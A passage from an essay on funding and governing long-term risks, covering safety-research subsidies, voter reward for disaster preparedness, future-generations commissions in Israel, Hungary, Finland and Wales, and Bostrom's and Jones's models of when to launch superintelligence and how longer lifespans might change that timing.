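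The overlap also makes safety research hard to reward. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Scores on several popular tests, including one of truthfulness, rose largely because the models were more capable. A government that paid for better scores on such tests would be subsidising capability. More capable models scored worse on some other tests, such as those that check whether a model lacks knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so these tests are better targets for funding.

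Arbel replies that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so they would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to it. This answers the worry about fraud, but an honest safety project can still produce a discovery that makes AI more powerful. Even safety research with no such side effect may encourage labs to move faster. In Gan's model, this speed-up cancels about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research.

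Funders can reduce the problem by choosing work that protects people without improving any model. They could pay outsiders to test for dangerous capabilities, or develop ways to check whether a data centre is exceeding a limit. Zaremba's plans for preventing pandemics include protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would help against a dangerous virus whether or not anyone had used AI to design it.

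## Can political institutions give weight to the future?

Governments can fund research that markets neglect, but the politicians who approve the money have often left office by the time the research produces benefits. The mayor in the flood example has other reasons to delay besides a four-year term. If the wall works, few residents will thank the mayor, because they never see the flood it prevented. The people who pay may also be better organised than those who gain. Suppose the town charges 20 riverside businesses $500,000 each to cover the $10 million cost. They will hire lawyers and fill the council chamber. The $60 million of savings, shared among 60,000 households, comes to $1,000 each in 30 years. That is worth about $410 today at a 3% discount rate, so hardly any households would campaign for the wall.

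In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill say elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. They attribute this partly to pressure to react instantly to news, donors with short time horizons, and budget estimates that cover a decade or less.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters encourage this neglect. They combined US county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They counted payments for lost crops and debris removal as relief, and flood control and emergency planning as preparedness. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more.

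Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% rise in preparedness spending cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep preventing damage in later cycles, though they wear out. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, each cycle's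 savings count for about a third less than those of the cycle before, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar.

The $15 is an average for past projects. If governments chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle, but even the low end would repay the cost.

Voters may respond more to personal payments than to public goods, whenever the benefit arrives. In the study, they rewarded only payments to individuals. They ignored relief that served everyone, such as clearing debris, and even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Short-sightedness may therefore not be the main explanation, despite the study's title. A preference for personal benefits would help explain why a government found a way to pay for weight-loss drugs, which patients receive directly, while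 basic research on ageing gets less than 1% of the NIH budget.

Voters may not have noticed the spending. Excluding grants to fire departments, spending on preparedness never exceeded $1.59 a person in the three years before an election. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that traced opposition to preparedness mainly to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, not to a lack of experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study which found that voters valued preparedness more than legislators assumed. People give up nothing by supporting preparedness in a survey, so the election results are better evidence of what politicians can expect. But the surveys suggest that voters' attitudes aren't the main obstacle.

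### When governments do pay in advance

People may care about the future and still doubt that a government will keep its promises. In a survey experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked Americans about pension reform. Support was lower when the benefits were due later, mainly because people were less sure that they would arrive, not because people were impatient. Their doubts are reasonable, since a later government can spend the money on something else.

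Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, argues that a government will accept costs now for gains later only if voters are unlikely to punish it, it can predict the gains with some confidence, and it has the institutional capacity to act. Jacobs compares pension decisions in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and calls the American reforms of 1977 and 1983 investment "as last resort". In 1983 the US pension system was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. Both parties then backed a deal that brought forward planned payroll tax increases and raised the pension age from 65 to 67 over the following decades.

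Canada acted with more time to spare. In the late 1990s its federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%. Because they acted together, neither level took all the blame. They put the surplus into a fund with independent managers, so ministers couldn't easily spend it.

A similar fund could pay for long trials of drugs against ageing, or for AI safety research. It would be easier to raid than a pension fund, though, because few people would notice the loss, whereas a raid on pensions would be noticed by millions of workers. The danger from AI is also much harder to forecast than the number of pensioners in 2050.

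### Bodies that speak for the future

A few countries have created an official or a committee to represent people who can't yet vote.

| Body | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Examine bills, demand information, ask for time to respond | Parliament appointed no successor and later repealed the law |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008–2012 | Investigate complaints, obtain documents, challenge decisions | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman |
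| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Study long-term questions and answer the government's report on the future | Still exists, and became permanent in 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Advise public bodies, review their conduct and make recommendations | Still exists, with a parliamentary committee calling for more powers |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, worked inside parliament with a small staff. He could ask for time to study a bill, and a request made close to a deadline could threaten the bill. This gave committees a reason to consult him early, which makes his influence on particular laws hard to trace. Two researchers told a Welsh parliamentary inquiry that the power to delay legislation ultimately led to the post's abolition, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026).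 Members of Israel's parliament also objected to the cost.

Hungary's ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, dealt mostly with complaints about pollution and building projects. For instance, he opposed a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj wine region. In 2012 a new constitution merged his office into that of the general ombudsman, and his successors needed the general ombudsman's backing to use most of the old powers. John and MacAskill take the Israeli and Hungarian cases as a sign that such powerful bodies are too partisan to survive a change of government. Hungary is weak evidence for this, because the government was rewriting the whole constitution and ended the separate ombudsman for minorities too. The same constitution protects natural resources for future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that clause to strike down a law that let people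 drill wells without a permit.

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament. The government sends it a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee replies. It rarely handles bills, so it threatens nobody, which probably helps explain why it has lasted. It mainly affects what members of parliament know, and nobody has measured how much this changes their votes.

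### Ten years of the Welsh act

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires more than 50 Welsh public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to consider long-term needs and try to prevent problems. The Future Generations Commissioner gives advice and can carry out a "section 20" review of a public body, which must respond to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. By March 2026 there had been two such reviews, both by the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) concerns a third, Project Ynni ("energy" in Welsh).

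Supporters often credit the Act with the cancellation of a motorway around Newport in 2019. Howe had opposed the road, but the first minister also cited its cost. In October 2026, before a new announcement about the motorway, the present commissioner, Derek Walker, issued a warning in Future Generations Wales' *Don't take Wales backwards*. A smaller change is easier to link to Walker's work. Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 of the boards that coordinate local services are now assessing climate risks, compared with half before his 2025 report.

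The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found mixed progress. Wales's auditor general had written in an April 2025 report that the Act was influencing planning and daily decisions but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Few people had heard of the Act, and nobody had used it successfully in court to challenge a decision. The committee thought the most pressing problem was the failure to build prevention into decisions. Walker had asked the Welsh Government to set aside money that could be spent only on prevention, and the auditor general had suggested other ways to protect such spending. The government rejected both recommendations, arguing that prevention should influence every decision and that a separate budget might undermine this broader approach. The committee did not accept this argument, which also seems convenient for a government under pressure to spend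 on immediate needs such as hospitals.

The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Ministers decide its budget, and a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from saving money for reviews. The committee wants parliament to appoint and fund future commissioners, and wants the government to consider letting commissioners take public bodies to court. The committee also asked for a review of the Act by June 2027. Walker planned to ask the government elected in May for a new response to his recommendations by 1 November 2026.

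### Ageing and AI on their agendas

None of these bodies has prioritised research on the biology of ageing. Finland's committee once studied technology that helps older people live at home, which is useful but doesn't slow ageing. Walker's office treats healthy life mainly as a matter of inequality, as in Future Generations Wales' *In Wales, your postcode could cost you 19 years of healthy life*.

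AI has had somewhat more attention. In 2021 the Finnish committee questioned GPT-3, an early language model, at a hearing. The Welsh commissioner's latest annual report has a chapter on AI (Future Generations Wales, 2026, *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026*). In November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity then backed a pause until someone had assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The dispute is more about land and the environment than about dangerous models. Wales has no frontier lab to regulate, and a pause there would hardly slow the AI race.

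### Assemblies, impact statements and an upper house

John and MacAskill propose stronger institutions, beginning with independent research offices inside government. The United States had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful. Congress closed it anyway, so even a body with no power to block anything can lose its funding.

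John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen at random and paid about as much as legislators. They would serve for about two years, question experts and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members wouldn't need donors or re-election, so they could recommend sacrifices that an elected politician would avoid. The main precedent John and MacAskill cite is Ireland's assembly of 2016, which prompted the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. Abortion affected living people who could vote on it, so the Irish case doesn't show that citizens would give something up for their great-grandchildren.

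A posterity impact statement would describe a bill's long-term effects and how its sponsors planned to reduce any harm. Legislators might face only embarrassment if the effects looked bad, or they might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Experience in Wales suggests that such statements could become mere paperwork. One campaign group told the Senedd committee that the Act often led to "tick-box exercises", and a council said that preparing the required assessment and plan took nearly half of each five-year cycle. Statements would be most useful for a few large decisions whose effects can be estimated, such as a new pension law.

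The most ambitious proposal is an upper house that would represent only future people, and every law would need its consent. Its members would be citizens and experts chosen at random. Decades later, their pensions would depend on how well they had met long-term targets, or on how the upper house of that time judged them. Even though people value distant money less, a large pension could be a strong incentive. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any country has now.

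Such pensions would work badly for rare disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.5% a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through 20 years without one. If careless members let the yearly risk double to 1%, that chance would still be 82%, and they would probably collect their full pensions. Members would also have to trust a government 30 years from now to pay them, and voters doubt promises of that kind.

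### Who can speak for people who don't exist yet?

Future people can't tell us what they want or dismiss a representative who gets it wrong. This hardly matters for some decisions, because they will almost certainly prefer to be healthy, to have clean water and not to live in the aftermath of a catastrophe. It matters more when a choice involves a trade-off. Walker can oppose data centres for the sake of future generations, and a technology company can defend them on the same grounds, because they might help to cure diseases. A guardian for the future would have no special knowledge of which is right, but it could make the government publish its assumptions, including the discount rate, so that other people could challenge them.

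A second objection is that these bodies either only advise and lack power, or have power without a mandate from voters. The four cases fit this pattern, since the two bodies that could obstruct decisions lost their independence or disappeared, and the two that mainly advise still exist. But there are only four cases, and Hungary's has another plausible explanation. Central banks also have great power without facing elections, though their goal is narrow. Voters can see within a few years whether prices are stable, but they have no similar test for the welfare of people in 2100.

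The Senedd committee's proposal is a sensible middle course because the commissioner could go to court, but a judge would make the decision. However, courts can be slow and inconsistent. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a forum post about John and MacAskill's ideas, proposes that a single agency enforce impact statements, since a government could replace the agency's head if its judgements were unreasonable. But the government could just as easily do so because it found the judgements inconvenient.

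Ireland addressed the question of a mandate by having the assembly propose a change and voters decide on it. The same method could settle whether to create a protected fund for research on ageing or AI safety. Voters might refuse to pay, but a referendum would at least bring the choice to their attention. If Bechtel and Mannino are right that opposition to preparedness comes mostly from poor information, a referendum could reduce that opposition.

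## Does the hope of longer life make people careful or hasty with AI?

A guardian for future generations would probably want AI to develop slowly. People alive now have a reason to prefer speed, because about 170,000 of them die every day and a powerful enough AI might find a way to stop ageing. The hope of a much longer life could therefore lead them to accept more danger. But someone who expected to live to 150 without help from AI would have less reason to hurry.

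### The argument for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares mortality to a condition that is fatal if untreated, and building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for it. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not of those who might be born later.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy only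 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

More generally, launching now gives people more good years than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the limits would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% and from 33% to 67%.

These limits don't account for discounting, which removes most of the value of distant centuries. The undiscounted figures in the first two rows of the table are Bostrom's, and the others apply the same reasoning to more cases.

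| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 remaining years | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 remaining years | 97% | 44% |
| The same, but the treatments take ten years to arrive | 96% | 31% |

### How long to wait

Launching now or never is an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the danger while people go on dying. The danger starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. The best waiting time, t, is

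t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the danger is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then cuts the danger by about 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so these deaths reduce overall survival by only about 1.25 points. Waiting remains worthwhile until the danger has dropped to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

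| Danger at the start | Best wait, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the best wait before launch because it reduces the value of extra centuries much more than that of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little. With progress of 1% a year, no discounting and a 50% risk of failure, it is best to launch immediately.

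The best wait also depends on age. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the same formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also proposes waiting after training, but for less time. In a race, however, a late pause may be the hardest kind to keep, because the lab is then closest to winning.

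Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A pause might drive research into secret or military programmes, for example, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Is the prize wealth or health?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers economic growth instead of medicine, and asks what chance of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as their income rises. When a person's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones finds that people should accept a 33% chance of extinction if γ is 1, but no more than about 2% if γ is 2 or 3.

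The drop is this steep because wealth can improve a life only up to a limit when γ is above 1. In Jones's model, a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) puts the limit at 7 times if γ is 2, and 6.5 times if γ is 3. Few people would risk their lives to raise that value from six to at most seven.

If AI also halved death rates through better medicine, even people with γ at 3 should accept a risk of about 25% that AI kills them. Extra consumption adds little to an already comfortable life, but another year of that life is worth about as much as the year before. A selfish person also doesn't care whether cancer or AI kills them, so a lower risk of dying from cancer can offset a higher risk of dying from AI.

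Jones and Bostrom use quite different models, but in both, if people are fairly averse to risk, better health justifies a much larger gamble on AI than greater wealth alone would. The case for haste therefore depends on AI's medical benefits being real and widely shared.

### Who and what the calculation leaves out

The most obvious omission is everyone not yet born. If only humanity's survival mattered, individual deaths during the wait would not count, and the only reason to hurry would be the chance of some other catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, and the danger from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The best wait under Bostrom's formula is then about 38 years, when the danger is below 1%, instead of 9.4 years, when it is still 19%.

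In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. This is an externality because people alive now would get the extra years, while much of the loss from a failed launch would fall on people who could never object.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that his earlier papers took the opposite view. He also argued that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than all possible future people. One critic replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive were otherwise happy. Both points seem right, since people can give the future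 less weight than the present and still give it some.

Giving future generations even a little weight is enough to change the answer. One reader recalculated the best launch date assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting danger of 20%, falling by a tenth a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the danger at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. This seems to me the strongest objection, because it removes most of the reason to hurry even if we accept all of Bostrom's hopes for medicine.

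People also care about more than the length of their own lives. Bostrom accepts that grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but suggests that younger people's concern for their parents would roughly cancel this out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that this still covers only people alive today, and that most people would reject the gamble if asked. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. By comparison, a patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life. Replying to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that one can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice.

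In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not choose treatments that let them live to at least 120. Bostrom suspects that such answers reflect how unpleasant old age is now. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little from it about whether people would risk everyone's death for an extra thousand years of life.

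Another reader pointed out that the calculation is the same if the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. Almost nobody would approve of that. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97% limit is only the point below which a launch raises life expectancy, not a measure of acceptable risk. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. These are reasonable answers, but they mean expected years of life can't settle the question.

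It is also unclear who would get the treatments. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and no one else's lifespan changed, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. An AI that obeyed its owners could also let a few people permanently dominate everyone else, and the models do not account for outcomes worse than death.

### Would slower ageing make people less hasty?

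Bostrom accepts that people who want AI soon because it might save their lives would have a reason to wait if they could live longer by other means. In one of his examples, people become confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than would die during a ten-year wait today. In the online discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the timelines that are best for existing people.

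So donors might fund research on ageing partly to reduce the danger from AI. To show how much this could achieve, the table applies Bostrom's timing formula to several changes, assuming that the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and that nobody discounts the future. The 2.2 extra years are the gain from slower ageing in the scenario by Goldman and colleagues.

| Change | Best wait | Danger at launch |
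|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 2.2 more years of life expectancy | 9.8 years | 17.8% |
| 40 more years of life expectancy | 15.3 years | 10.0% |
| Safety research removes 11% of the danger each year instead of 10% | 9.2 years | 17.2% |

A breakthrough that doubled remaining life expectancy would help a great deal. A more realistic advance would add about five months to the wait and lower the danger by less than a percentage point, whereas slightly faster safety research would lower it by about 1.5 points. Nobody knows what either improvement would cost, but safety research seems the more direct use of money for a donor who cares only about the danger from AI.

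In Bostrom's more detailed model, even a complete success against ageing has a limited effect on the best length of pause after AGI arrives. In one scenario with a starting danger of 50%, it lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate. At a 1.5% rate, the best pause would be almost 15 years. Much of the safety progress comes early in the pause, and once hardly anyone is dying, impatience becomes the main reason not to wait.

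The research would also have to succeed soon. The TAME trial hasn't begun and ARPA-H's experts need years to validate their measures, but Amodei already wants a law against full recursive self-improvement. Bostrom thinks medical breakthroughs without AGI are more plausible if AGI is several decades away. A reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in detail but never estimated the chance of such a breakthrough, and he replied that he had nothing numerical to add.

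A firm expectation of a treatment would be enough to change people's calculations, even before the treatment arrived. But people would need trial results to be that confident, and promising ideas from Sirtris, resTORbio and Unity all failed. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the laboratory work. Bostrom sees this as another reason to pause late instead of early, though he notes that new treatments would still need long trials.

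Some of Bostrom's readers preferred cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, fewer lives would be lost to a delay in AI development. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but almost nobody signs up.

Another doubt is whether the people who set the pace of AI would respond. A lab racing for a commercial prize has little reason to slow down just because its customers expect to live longer. The prospect of a longer life might affect its founder, though. The founder in the earlier example, who valued a catastrophe at −600, would stay out of the race if that prospect lowered the value below −750. But the founder would still join if a longer life also raised the value of winning in the same proportion, by giving more years to enjoy the money and fame.

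### Do people with longer lives plan further ahead?

In theory, the hope of longer life should make people more careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on a model by the economist Olivier Blanchard in which the chance of dying makes even a perfectly patient person discount the future. Someone with a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year has a 47% chance of being alive in 30 years to enjoy a benefit. If the yearly chance were half as large, it would be 69%. The risk of human extinction similarly makes people discount the future. According to the paper's subtitle, acknowledging this risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

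Testing the theory is difficult because people who live longer also tend to be healthier and richer, and either could explain why they invest more. Huntington's disease makes a better test possible because people with the same family risk can have very different life expectancies. It is an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and kills within about 20 years, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, compared people who had learned while young that they carried the gene with people who had learned that they didn't. Those who expected shorter lives completed less education and job training. They also took fewer steps to protect their health, such as avoiding smoking.

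But people don't always want to know how long they're likely to live. In a companion paper, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), the same researchers found that few people at risk took the genetic test before they had symptoms, although it is cheap and accurate. Those who weren't tested made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the gene. So a change in life expectancy may affect people's plans only if they are willing to believe it.

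Evidence about healthy people comes from Sri Lanka, where better maternal care cut the risk of dying in childbirth by about 70% between 1946 and 1953. This raised girls' life expectancy but not boys'. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (2009), Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney compared girls with boys across districts where the risk had fallen by different amounts. Girls' life expectancy at 15 and years of schooling both rose by about 4%. Since the girls had not yet had children, better health during their school years can't easily explain the change.

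Together these studies make a good case that people invest more when they expect to live longer. But the return on schooling goes to the pupil and her family, so the studies don't show that people with longer lives do more to protect strangers, which is what AI safety mostly requires. In Roe's terms, a longer life might make people less short-sighted without making them less selfish.

Longer lives could give people more reason to prevent distant harms. A 60-year-old has little personal interest in a flood wall whose benefits are 30 years away, but she would have more if she expected to live to 110. Some harms that now fall on later generations would fall on the people who caused them. However, slower ageing would not change terms of office or contracts, which create many of the short horizons that matter most. A mayor would still face an election in four years, and a chief executive's shares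 would still vest on a fixed date.

### Would long-lived leaders block change?

Longer lives could also keep the same people in charge for longer. The best evidence that this might slow progress comes from science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived on. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The 
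papers by these non-collaborators drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

When they died, few of the stars held posts that let them block other people's grants or papers. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge an established leader, although the star's former collaborators could still keep newcomers out. The study measures what a field gains from new entrants, but not what it loses when a brilliant person dies 20 years early. Slower ageing would also give the challengers longer careers. Still, ageing research might suffer if the people who chose today's leading theories remained in charge for another 40 years.

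The danger depends on the political system. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not noticeably after a democratic leader died. People ruled by a bad dictator may have to wait for him to die because, unlike voters in a democracy, they can't vote him out.

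AI companies lie somewhere in between. Slower ageing could extend the control of Anthropic's founders by decades, because their special share lasts as long as at least three of them remain. The power of OpenAI's Foundation doesn't depend on how long particular people live, but its directors don't face voters either. The remedy is to limit how long anyone can hold a powerful post, rather than how long they live. A lab could set a date for its founders' votes to expire, and a university could rotate its department heads while letting older scientists keep working.
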